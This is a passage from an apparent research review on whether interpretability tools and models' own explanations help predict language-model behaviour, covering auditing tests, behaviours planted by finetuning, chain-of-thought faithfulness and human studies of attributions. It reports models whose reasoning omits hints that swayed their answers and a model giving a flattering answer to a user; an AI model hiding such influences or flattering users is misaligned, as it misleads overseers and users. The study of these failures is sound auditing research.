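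Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs especially for generating hypotheses. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the NLA's output suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. But Karvonen and colleagues, whose CHIVE pipeline tests explanations of natural behaviour, found that language models could often guess such causes without the tool. They described this behaviour and three others to two older Claude models and asked for the five most likely causes of each. For each model and behaviour, the NLA's suggested cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. If so, auditors have less need for a tool that suggests causes than for one that shows which suggested cause is right.

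### Behaviour that nobody planted

CHIVE tests this by asking a predictor whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave some predictors only the conversation and let others also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. Each score is the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

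| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved on the transcript for any predictor, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. Varying the number of consultations and the amount of activity the predictor could read made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts.

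The predictors did take the tools' output into account. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions gave no sign that Gemma represented MiniLM's limitation, so the predictor lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25. It was right to do so, because Gemma didn't change its recommendation.

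In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA described famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default wouldn't matter. But changing it eliminated the behaviour. The predictor without the NLA had favoured the right answer.

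The descriptions usually mention what the edit changes and the behaviour, but they almost never say that one causes the other. Karvonen and colleagues used a language model to check what the NLA wrote for 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour. It found an explicit causal statement for three of them, or 0.6%. The figure was still only 1.2% when the check included every position in the transcript, so the low rate wasn't just due to which positions the predictor used. This check covered only the NLA. Less explicit clues were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its score by just 0.001.

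Predictors also tended to treat the lack of a stated cause as evidence that the edit would have no effect. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on claims where the edit changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% where it didn't, so its overall accuracy stayed about the same.

*ALMANACS* (2023) found a similar null result earlier. It tested whether explanations helped a language model predict another model's behaviour on new inputs, in scenarios covering twelve safety-related topics such as ethical reasoning. The explanations included Integrated Gradients, attention weights and the reasons given by the model being predicted. Averaged over the topics, none improved predictions more than giving no explanation did. The tools and models are now old, but the result shows that the difficulty predates tools that describe a model's activity in words.

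### Why the tools find planted behaviour

Activation oracles and SAEs had done better in auditing games, and one likely reason is that training a behaviour into a model changes its activations in a detectable way. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 models before and after such training. They ran both versions of each model on random web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first few words. This difference revealed the planted behaviour even though the text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, for example, the difference pointed to words such as "culinary", and adding it to the model's activations produced text about cakes.

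An agent with this information identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without it identified the subject for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. Minder and colleagues think the models overfit because every training example concerned the same subject, so a model could improve its predictions by always representing that subject internally. To test this, they removed the difference while the models were running. The models became worse at predicting the planted documents, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text.

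An investigator can use such a trace by looking for an unexpected concept. In CHIVE, the cause is already in the prompt. When the default setting of a tool leads Gemma to choose "xqc", we would expect to find the name in the model's activity whether or not it caused the choice. To find a planted behaviour, a tool only has to detect an odd concept, while CHIVE requires it to identify which of many expected concepts mattered. Success at finding planted behaviours is therefore weak evidence that a tool will succeed on CHIVE.

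Even among planted behaviours, a tool's success depends heavily on how the model was trained. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They used several training methods, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models the researchers trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models of a different family trained on those models' outputs, even though both groups showed the quirk about as often. Quirks were also harder to find when the researchers worked them into part of a model's original training, which is closer to how a natural habit would arise, than when they added them afterwards.

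Minder and colleagues hoped that mixing unrelated data into the training would make planted behaviours more realistic. An equal amount of ordinary text was enough to make their agents fail. But when Szablewski and colleagues tried the same proportion, the oracles' accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. There is no standard way yet to plant a behaviour that is as hard to detect as a natural one. A high score in an auditing game is therefore weak evidence of success on natural behaviours unless it holds across several ways of planting behaviours.

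One limit of CHIVE is that nobody knows the highest score a predictor could reach without running the edit, since the effects of some edits may be unpredictable from any available information. If the transcript is enough to predict nearly everything that can be predicted, even an excellent tool would add little. The MiniLM case suggests there is at least some room for improvement, though we can't tell how much from one example.

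The ban on imitating the edit also meant that predictors could read the model's activity but not alter it to see what happened. The test covered only tools that describe activity, much like the ones that failed in Pando, and no gradient-based methods, so CHIVE doesn't contradict the one positive white-box result in Pando. An obvious next step would be to try relevance patching on CHIVE's claims, although strict rules might exclude it because a gradient estimates what a small edit would do.

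Pando restricts black-box methods too, because its agents can't choose which cases to see. An auditor who can change one field and rerun the model can directly observe the effect that a gradient only estimates. Both tests rule out the simplest way of watching a model, which is to edit the input and see whether the output changes. That makes sense for measuring what the internals contain, but it means relevance patching's gain of about four points over the examples alone was measured against an observer who wasn't allowed to experiment.

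## Do a model's own explanations predict what it does?

The easiest way to get an explanation of a model's behaviour is to ask the model. In Pando, these explanations were also the most useful, as long as the researchers had trained the model to give its true reasons. Ordinary models don't get this training because nobody knows the rules they follow, so researchers have to compare their explanations with their behaviour. The early results of these comparisons were discouraging.

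### Hints that explanations leave out

In the best-known test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question twice, once unchanged and once with an added hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model reliably switches to B when the hint is there, the hint caused the switch, and we would expect a faithful explanation to mention it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models' chains of thought can leave it out. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts that text suggesting an answer significantly shifted the models' outputs, but their written reasoning didn't refer to it. Instead, the models interpreted the evidence selectively, so that their reasoning seemed to lead to the suggested answer. Later work found the same problem in models trained to reason at length, some of which wrote that they saw no hint while evidently using one.

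Newer models still often fail to mention hints that changed their answers. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, to explain answers that a hint had changed. Its explanations cited the hint 38% of the time on exam questions, but almost never when the hint was the user's own opinion about who had behaved badly in a personal dispute.

Explanations can also leave out causes that nobody planted. One prompt required Qwen3-8B to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a short story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and the reason given in its chain of thought was that the show had been a big hit. But the show was also first on the list, and when Karvonen and colleagues moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Someone who believed the stated reason would not have predicted that drop.

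An explanation can fail the hint test in two ways, by omitting a hint that mattered or by citing one that didn't. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* combines the two in one score,

$$\text{G-mean}=\sqrt{\text{recall}\times\text{specificity}} .$$

Recall is the share of influenced answers for which a reader of the explanation detects the influence. Specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers for which the reader detects none. Plain accuracy would be misleading. If hints change 16% of a model's answers, a reader who always says "no influence" is right 84% of the time, but has a recall of zero and therefore a G-mean of zero.

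It's less clear what a low score means. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes the pessimistic view, while *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to examine option B more closely, and the reasons it then writes down could be the ones it uses. The explanation would still be incomplete, because a reader wouldn't expect the answer to change when the hint was removed. But the test covers only one cause, which the researcher chose because models tend not to mention it. Readers could still learn a good deal from an explanation that fails the test about how the model would respond to other changes.

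### Plausible explanations aren't more precise

In 2023, Chen and colleagues tested explanations on a wider range of questions. They measured precision, which is how often a reader's inferences from an explanation match the model's answers to related questions. On yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Precision ranged from 85% to 93% on a second task, choosing which of two replies people would prefer. The models were less accurate on this second task, so explanations can be precise even when the task is harder.

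Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in precision between chains of thought and explanations written after the answer. For GPT-4 on the yes-or-no questions, the explanations written afterwards scored slightly higher. The team had expected chains of thought to be more precise, because the model can draw on that reasoning when it answers.

They also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was. Each question had four explanations, from two models in two formats, and they checked whether the more plausible ones were also more precise. The correlation was 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the formula. Raters' judgements of plausibility correlated with each other at about 0.38, so disagreement among raters doesn't explain the result. Noise in the precision scores might explain some of it, since each score for the yes-or-no questions was based on only about six usable follow-up questions.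 Still, the result gives developers little reason to expect that rewarding explanations people like will make explanations more accurate.

These precision figures can't show that the explanations helped, because Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well readers predict the answers without explanations.

### Gains on real records

Mayne and colleagues included that baseline, and their results are the best evidence in favour of self-explanations. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Most of the questions describe a real record in words, such as a patient's age, chest pain and cholesterol, and ask for a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether the patient has heart disease. Five other language models then predicted the tested model's answer about a similar record, once with its explanation and once without.

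Explanations from all 18 models raised the predictors' average accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the largest possible gain. With the best explanations, the predictors made about a third fewer mistakes. The results were similar when the predictors read the models' reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users. Larger Qwen 3 models gave more useful explanations, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models. More reasoning effort helped little.

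However, about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The smallest models had the highest rates, but the rate for GPT-5.2 was still 7.7%. In one of these GPT-5.2 cases, a self-driving car had to continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, killing the four men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

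Mayne and colleagues tested whether models hide social biases behind respectable principles by checking which changes to a record made misleading explanations more common. When the task was to predict a person's income, changes in education and occupation made them more common, while changes in sex, race and age made no difference. In the dilemmas about self-driving cars, changes related to social values had only a small effect. The models seem mostly to have had trouble putting technical judgements into words. Even so, of all the datasets, explanations helped least on the dilemmas, with 6% of the possible gain, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes.

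The gains may not extend to less structured tasks. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on the odd behaviours that their CHIVE pipeline had found in ordinary conversations, such as Gemma's mistake about the range of a random number. Explanations from two Qwen models didn't help the five predictors they tested. They suggest that the tasks may account for the difference. A patient's record has a handful of named fields, and a short explanation can list the ones that mattered. The cause of a strange mistake could be anything in the prompt, and a model that had noticed the misleading parameter names might not have made the mistake.

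### Weaker readers gain more

Explanations also help some readers more than others. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth) used the same yes-or-no questions as Chen and colleagues and had a weaker and a stronger language model predict the answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. Chains of thought and explanations written after the answer again helped about equally.

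Part of these large gains may come from the predictors answering more often. On one type of follow-up question, the weaker predictor was right only 40.5% of the time without an explanation, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. The predictors could say that they couldn't infer the answer, and the accuracy figure probably counts this as a mistake. If so, an explanation could raise the score just by making the predictor guess.

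The explanations did reduce one common error, which is to assume that a model will repeat its first answer on the follow-up question. When GPT-4's first answer was wrong, its explanation made predictors less likely to assume this, by 20 to 30 percentage points, on follow-up questions written by language models. The reduction was smaller or absent on the other follow-up questions, which Hong and Roth produced by fixed rules such as replacing "all" with "some".

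Hong and Roth also tested 28 people on GPT-4's explanations, and the gain nearly disappeared. People predicted the model's answers correctly 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. Their confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Participants' written comments suggest when explanations help. People did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question, and badly when it contained a vivid but irrelevant detail. One person read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

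The language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on questions with just two possible answers. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but on the narrower task of deciding what an explanation entails. Most of the evidence on self-explanations comes from automated predictors, and this result is a reason not to assume that the explanations would help people as much.

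### Quoted evidence and written reasons

A self-explanation might also do no better than a feature attribution put into words. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth compared the two on 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. Their attribution method altered parts of the passage to see which most affected the model's answer. A template then turned the result into a sentence, such as one saying that the model relied mainly on a certain sentence in the passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

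| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and its key words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Reason written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential parts, rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential words only | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

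Quoting one sentence from the passage helped much more than the reason the model gave after answering. The average gain was 13.8 points with one quoted sentence, 16.9 with three, and 21.5 with chains of thought. Rewriting the same evidence in more fluent prose removed most of the benefit, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that plausible explanations aren't more precise.

Both questions in a pair were about the same passage, so reasoning about one could reveal the answer to the other. In one example, the follow-up question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the predictor guessed that the model would answer 1890. With the chain of thought, which noted that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, the predictor correctly expected the model to say that there was no answer. Explanations that discuss the passage at length have more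 chances to help in this way, which may be why chains of thought did so much better than reasons written afterwards in this experiment but not in the two earlier ones.

Hong and Roth gave a predictor one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised the predictor's score by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about the passage rather than about Llama. Chains of thought would also become less informative if models began to solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

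### Training models to explain themselves

Developers can use a score for how well an explanation predicts behaviour to train a model to give better explanations. Hase and Potts did this with a method that runs the model on a question with and without a hint. A second language model reads the reasoning from the hinted version and predicts the answer without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state that the hint influenced it, with up to ten attempts. Training then makes the successful versions more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

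One question described a woman who ate the last doughnut after her husband said he was saving it, and the user added that this was probably fine. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed and didn't mention the user's view in its reasoning. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." It still gave the flattering answer, but a reader could now tell why. The method rewards models only for admitting an influence, even if they don't resist it.

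On one dataset of logic problems, training raised the share of hint-influenced answers that a reader could detect from 12% to 87%. False alarms stayed below 3%, so the model had not simply learned to cite the hint every time. Telling a model exactly how the test works also helped, but much less than training did.

The skill was narrow, however. The training worked on new hints of the same general kind, but hardly on hints against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. On general follow-up questions, a separate round of training raised prediction accuracy by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, that gain came entirely from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, rather than from its explanations. Training on hints didn't improve results on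 general questions, or vice versa.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained models to describe general habits instead of single answers. In their simplest experiment, a language model learned to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own bias. The model learned the true bias of only half the coins and saw only flips of the rest. The researchers then asked it to state the biases of 40 of those remaining coins and scored each statement $p$ against a series of flips that the model itself had produced. If $h$ of the $n$ flips were heads, the score was

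$$h\log p+(n-h)\log(1-p),$$

which is highest when $p=h/n$. A model that produces seven heads in ten flips therefore does best by stating a bias of 0.7. Nobody has to supply the right answer, because the model's own behaviour provides it. On ten coins that this training never used, the match between stated and actual biases rose from an $R^2$ of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. A model that had learned the true biases of all the other coins reached 0.62.

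Pres and colleagues then had a model write short rules about which requests it would refuse. An outside model used each rule to write requests that the first model would refuse if the rule were accurate. The first model initially refused only 36% of them. After training on its explanations, it refused 92% and still complied with 99% of the requests that its rules allowed.

A rule can match a model's behaviour without being informative. Models often drifted towards saying they follow the principle "be safe", which is hard to contradict and predicts almost nothing. To counter this, the researchers asked for specific conditions and had several judges with different ethical outlooks score each rule, since such judges tend to disagree about what a vague rule requires. Training also needs examples on both sides of a rule. Qwen3-8B rarely refused anything, so little of its behaviour could show where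 its rule was wrong.

Researchers can also fix the mismatch between a model's rules and its behaviour by changing the behaviour. When Pres and colleagues trained the model to follow its own stated rules, the success rate of attempts to get harmful responses from it fell from 15% to 0.5%. But after this training, an outside model predicted the model's responses less accurately with the rules than without them, because the training had changed the responses without making the vague rules any clearer.

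### Predicting an edit and explaining in words

Karvonen and colleagues used the CHIVE investigations to train models on more varied behaviour. One set of models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit to the prompt would change their response. Another set learned to write out the causes in full, along with the experiments that supported them. None of the training data targeted planted hints, so hints were a good test of whether the training carried over. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B attributed its answer to a user's stated opinion about a personal dispute, both when the opinion had changed the answer and when it had not.

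| Training | Question | Opinion changed the answer | Opinion made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Would your answer change without it? | 100% | 100% |
| Yes-or-no predictions | Would your answer change without it? | 82% | 9% |
| None | Why did you answer that? | 1% | 1% |
| Written explanations | Why did you answer that? | 84% | 82% |

The model trained on yes-or-no predictions learned to distinguish cases where the user's opinion mattered from cases where it didn't. The model trained on written explanations learned to cite the opinion nearly every time, although its training data came from the same investigations. Qwen3.5-397B did better with written explanations, citing the opinion in 61% of the cases where it mattered and 31% of those where it didn't. With yes-or-no questions, it almost never reported an influence that wasn't there, but it detected only 11% of the real ones.

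Written explanations also misled strong readers on new CHIVE cases. This may understate what the models had learned, because an explanation can name a real cause without showing how the model would respond to the particular edit in the question. Karvonen and colleagues found that in cases with a single clear trigger, training made models more likely to name it. They treat this finding as preliminary because the same pipeline produced both the training data and the answers.

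A yes-or-no prediction is easier to learn because someone else has already proposed the possible cause. But users usually ask a model to explain itself because they don't know what the possible causes are.

### Do models have privileged access to themselves?

After training on yes-or-no predictions, both Qwen models predicted their own behaviour about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did by reading the same transcripts. This leaves open whether a model knows anything about itself that an outsider couldn't find out. Researchers call such knowledge *privileged access*, and two tests for it had opposite results.

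Mayne and colleagues compared models' own explanations with explanations borrowed from other model families. The models' own explanations were better for predicting their behavior in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points on the normalized scale, even when the outside model was stronger. The advantage was smallest for Gemma 3, but that family doesn't reason before answering, as the other four do, so access to a private reasoning trace can't be the whole reason for the advantage. The effect is small, however. If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations, three normalized points amount to less than one percentage point of accuracy.

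Karvonen and colleagues used a *cross-training* test, which Binder and colleagues had introduced in 2024. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 24,000 examples of how edits changed its own behaviour, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same examples about Qwen. If Qwen had privileged access, it should have predicted its own behaviour better than Llama could. It didn't, and when the researchers reversed the roles, Llama was no better than Qwen at predicting Llama's behaviour.

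The two results can both be right, because the outside models in the two tests have very different amounts of information about the model being predicted. Suppose one model relies heavily on age when it diagnoses heart disease, while another relies on cholesterol. Both diagnose a certain patient as ill, and each explains its diagnosis. The first model's explanation is the better guide to how it will diagnose a younger patient, because it mentions age. The second model has only one of the first model's answers to go on, and that answer doesn't reveal the role of age. Mayne and colleagues' test would therefore show an advantage for the first model. But if the second model were trained on thousands of the first model's diagnoses, as it would be in the cross-training test, it could learn how much age matters, and the advantage would disappear.

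On this reading, self-explanations contain information specific to the model, but an outsider could learn it from the model's behaviour. Other differences between the experiments could also matter. Mayne and colleagues tested written explanations, mostly about tidy records, from models that included some of the strongest available at the time. Karvonen and colleagues tested yes-or-no answers about odd behaviour from two small models. Training might also change a model's behaviour so much that its training examples no longer describe it. Karvonen and colleagues checked this by training a version of Qwen whose ordinary behaviour stayed almost the same, and it predicted no better.

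Other cross-training results are mixed. Karvonen and colleagues report that Binder and colleagues found no privileged access in tests with hints, while Li and colleagues found it in 2026, using the same two small models as CHIVE. The effect may be fragile. A model may also need to learn its own general habits from examples before it can use any privileged access, and CHIVE's varied cases may require more examples than hints do.

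The cross-training result may not matter much to someone using a chatbot. Users don't have 24,000 labelled examples of the model's behaviour, so an explanation that tells them what those examples would have shown is still useful. The result matters more to a developer who hopes that models will report things no outside test can reveal, such as a suspicion that they are being tested. Mayne and colleagues also leave open whether their gains would hold for a model with a reason to hide its motives. Repeating their comparison after giving the outside models a few thousand of the other model's answers to learn from could narrow the dispute by showing how much of the advantage remains.

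## Do explanations help people predict a model's outputs?

In most tests of self-explanations, language models made the predictions, and the benefit nearly disappeared when 28 people made them instead. Researchers have tested other kinds of explanation, mainly feature attributions, in larger experiments with people. The results are mixed and depend heavily on the test's design, because people can often guess a classifier's output without learning anything from the explanation.

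### Separating the explanation from everything else

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 undergraduates with at least one course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions of classifiers' outputs. One classifier judged whether an excerpt from a film review was positive. Another used a table of personal details to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

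The students saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME listed five features with their weights. Anchor gave a condition, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the classifier would almost always give the same answer. The decision-boundary method edited the input step by step until the answer flipped. The prototype method showed the most similar case from a stored set of typical ones. A composite explanation combined all four.

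Students took a forward test, on new cases, and a counterfactual test, on edited ones. In both, they predicted the same answers twice, first without explanations and then with them. Before each round of the forward test, they studied the same 16 examples of the classifier's answers, with explanations added the second time. Hase and Bansal built in four controls:

- **They never explained the cases that students had to predict.** LIME's output includes the predicted probability, so anyone who saw it for a test case could read off the answer.
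- **They measured accuracy without explanations first.** Otherwise the explanation would get credit for what people learn from the examples alone.
- **They chose cases so that the classifier was right on half of them.** The income classifier was normally right 83% of the time. On ordinary cases, a student who always recognised the true answer would therefore predict 83% of its outputs while knowing nothing about it. On the balanced cases, the same student would score 50%.
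- **They required an answer to every case.** An Anchor rule covers only cases that meet its condition. If students could skip the rest, a very narrow rule could earn a high score on a few easy cases.

The table shows how many percentage points each method added. It groups the same answers in two ways, by type of data and by type of test.

| | Text | Tabular data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
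|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations (%) | 62.7 | 70.7 | 69.7 | 63.1 |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these changes, only LIME's gain on tabular data and the prototype method's gain in counterfactual tests were statistically significant. The other explanations may still have helped. The margins of error were about 8 to 13 points, so the experiment would usually have missed a real gain of five points. Halving those margins would have taken roughly four times as much data.

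The two positive results are also uncertain. With twenty comparisons at the usual 5% significance threshold, we would expect about one to look significant by chance even if no explanation had any effect. The prototype method is also itself a network, built to classify inputs by their resemblance to prototypes, so its result doesn't show how to explain an ordinary network.

One test item shows why a reasonable explanation may not help. The classifier called this review positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." An edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and also changed "rich" and "human", and the classifier called it negative. Anchor's explanation was that "bittersweet" was sufficient for a positive answer, which did not help students predict the answer for a review without that word. LIME gave the altered words such small weights that a reader would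 not have expected the answer to flip. After seeing the explanations, students got this item right in only 7 of 13 attempts.

### Learning what matters without learning to predict

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, rightly point out that Hase and Bansal's students always worked without explanations first and with them second, so they may have improved through practice. But students with the other four methods had the same practice on the tabular data and gained at most 5.3 points, so practice probably doesn't account for all of LIME's gain. Relying on memory may have reduced the students' gains, because they couldn't look back at the 16 examples while predicting, and some reported trouble remembering what they had learned.

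In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave people far more opportunity to learn. Their 173 participants worked with classifiers that distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People do this only slightly better than chance, so participants had few preconceptions to rely on. After guessing the classifier's answer to a practice review, they could edit the review and see the answer, the confidence and any highlighted words change within seconds. They made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so they saw the classifier's response to about 225 different texts. To limit forgetting, they took a test review without highlights after every two practice reviews.

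The explanations still didn't improve their predictions. One classifier was linear, meaning it adds up a weight for each word. People who saw the weights correctly predicted 54.5% of its answers, and people who didn't predicted 53.1%. For a classifier based on BERT, a neural language model, the group without explanations scored 57.1%. The four groups with explanations scored between 55.7% and 60.5%, and none differed significantly from the group without them. These figures include guesses from the start of the session, before anyone had learned much, so they may understate any later improvement.

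Arora and colleagues also asked participants to edit each review to make the classifier less confident, without changing the experience the guest described. One type of explanation did help with this task. The researchers trained a linear model to imitate BERT, and for one group they highlighted words according to the linear model's weights and listed the 20 words that model associated most strongly with each class. On test reviews, which were shown without this help, the group reversed BERT's answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 12.4% for people who had never had explanations. LIME and Integrated Gradients gave no such advantage on test reviews.

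A linear classifier shows how people can become better at changing an answer but not at predicting it. Its score for a review is

$$s=b+\sum_j w_jx_j,$$

where $b$ is a constant, $w_j$ is the weight of word $j$ and $x_j$ measures how prominent the word is in the review. Deleting word $j$ changes the score by about $w_jx_j$, whatever the other words are. Someone who remembers a few heavily weighted words can therefore push the score in the right direction. But the answer depends on whether the whole sum is positive or negative, and the sum may have a hundred terms.

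*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result for images. Heatmaps helped people learn about some features that a network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its answers to new images.

### Better results with small tables

Explanations may help more when people have fewer feature scores to add up. In *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 335 people predicted a classifier's answers from tables with only five fields, such as a wine's acidity and alcohol content. Those who had practised with feature scores generally did better than those who had practised without them, even on test cases shown without scores. But they had also answered each practice case twice, before and after seeing the scores, so extra attention may explain part of the gain.

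When the scores remained visible during the test, people did best with signed scores, which show whether each field counts for or against an answer. This result is weaker evidence of understanding, because a reader can often work out the classifier's answer by adding up the bars. Hase and Bansal's first control was meant to prevent this. Rawshan and colleagues also built simulated participants, whose accuracy with signed scores did not change with practice, as we would expect if the answer can be worked out from the bars alone.

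Interviews with 20 students showed how people misuse unsigned scores, which show only how important each field is. One student decided that a wine was type 1 whenever "Vinegar Taint" had a higher importance score than alcohol, treating the scores as properties of the wine. Another tried to use the scores but gave up because the answers kept turning out wrong. In the main experiment, depending on the dataset, 22% to 35% of test sessions with unsigned scores best fitted a strategy that ignores the scores.

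A companion experiment in *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared two ways of summarising a whole classifier, a small decision tree and a list of weights. It tested 340 people on data about wine and mushrooms. People who had learned with the tree correctly predicted 78.7% of the classifier's answers about mushrooms when they could see the tree and 63.9% when they couldn't. For wine, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. Hiding the weights made no significant difference, so people seem to remember weights more easily than a tree. When people could see the explanation, they predicted answers about mushrooms better with the tree, but when they worked from memory, they predicted answers about wine better with the weights.

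The tree agreed with the classifier on 90% of the test cases, so anyone who followed it perfectly would have scored 90%. The experiment had no group that never saw an explanation, so it did not measure how much either format helped overall. The researchers also excluded 165 of 500 volunteers in one experiment and 300 of 640 in the other because they failed questions about the task and how to read the explanations. Less careful readers might benefit less.

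### Faithfulness scores and human prediction

Colin and colleagues used six attribution methods to test whether people understand a model better when its explanations are more faithful. If so, developers could compare methods by their faithfulness scores without running a user study. The researchers recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. Each person saw only one kind of map, which rules out the practice effect. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers to seven new images without maps. They could look back at the studied images while predicting.

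One network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. By the third round, people who had seen no maps correctly predicted 62.9% of its answers, and people who had seen GradCAM maps predicted 84.1%. Another network classified leaves from two plant families that can't be told apart by shape. SmoothGrad maps raised people's accuracy at predicting its answers in the third round from 78.6% to 86.3%. None of the methods helped with a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The researchers also gave some people maps of visually striking regions, computed without the network, to check whether any coloured map would help by making people pay closer attention. These maps didn't help.

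Colin and colleagues scored each method's faithfulness by deleting the pixels it ranked highest and measuring how much the network's output fell. The scores didn't predict which methods would help people. On the two tasks where maps helped, some of the least useful methods scored among the highest. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps and found that automated measures of faithfulness typically disagree with results from people. It also found that heatmaps often made no difference to people's performance and sometimes made it worse.

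Faithfulness may still matter to users, because deletion scores can be unreliable and the maps also differ in other ways. GradCAM's broad blobs, for instance, may be easier to read than scattered dots. To isolate the effect of faithfulness, researchers have to vary it while keeping everything else about the map the same.

### Explanations with a known share of error

Baer and colleagues did this with 200 people and a simulated classifier. Participants saw randomly wandering curves. In one short stretch of each curve, the researchers had added either a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B). The curves had many other ups and downs of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to find the stretch that mattered. In the fully correct version, the heatmap highlighted that stretch. In the other three, the researchers shifted the highlight sideways so that it overlapped the stretch by 85%, 70% or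 55%. Each person saw only one version. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the classifier's answers for 20 more without feedback. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the classifier used.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
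| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

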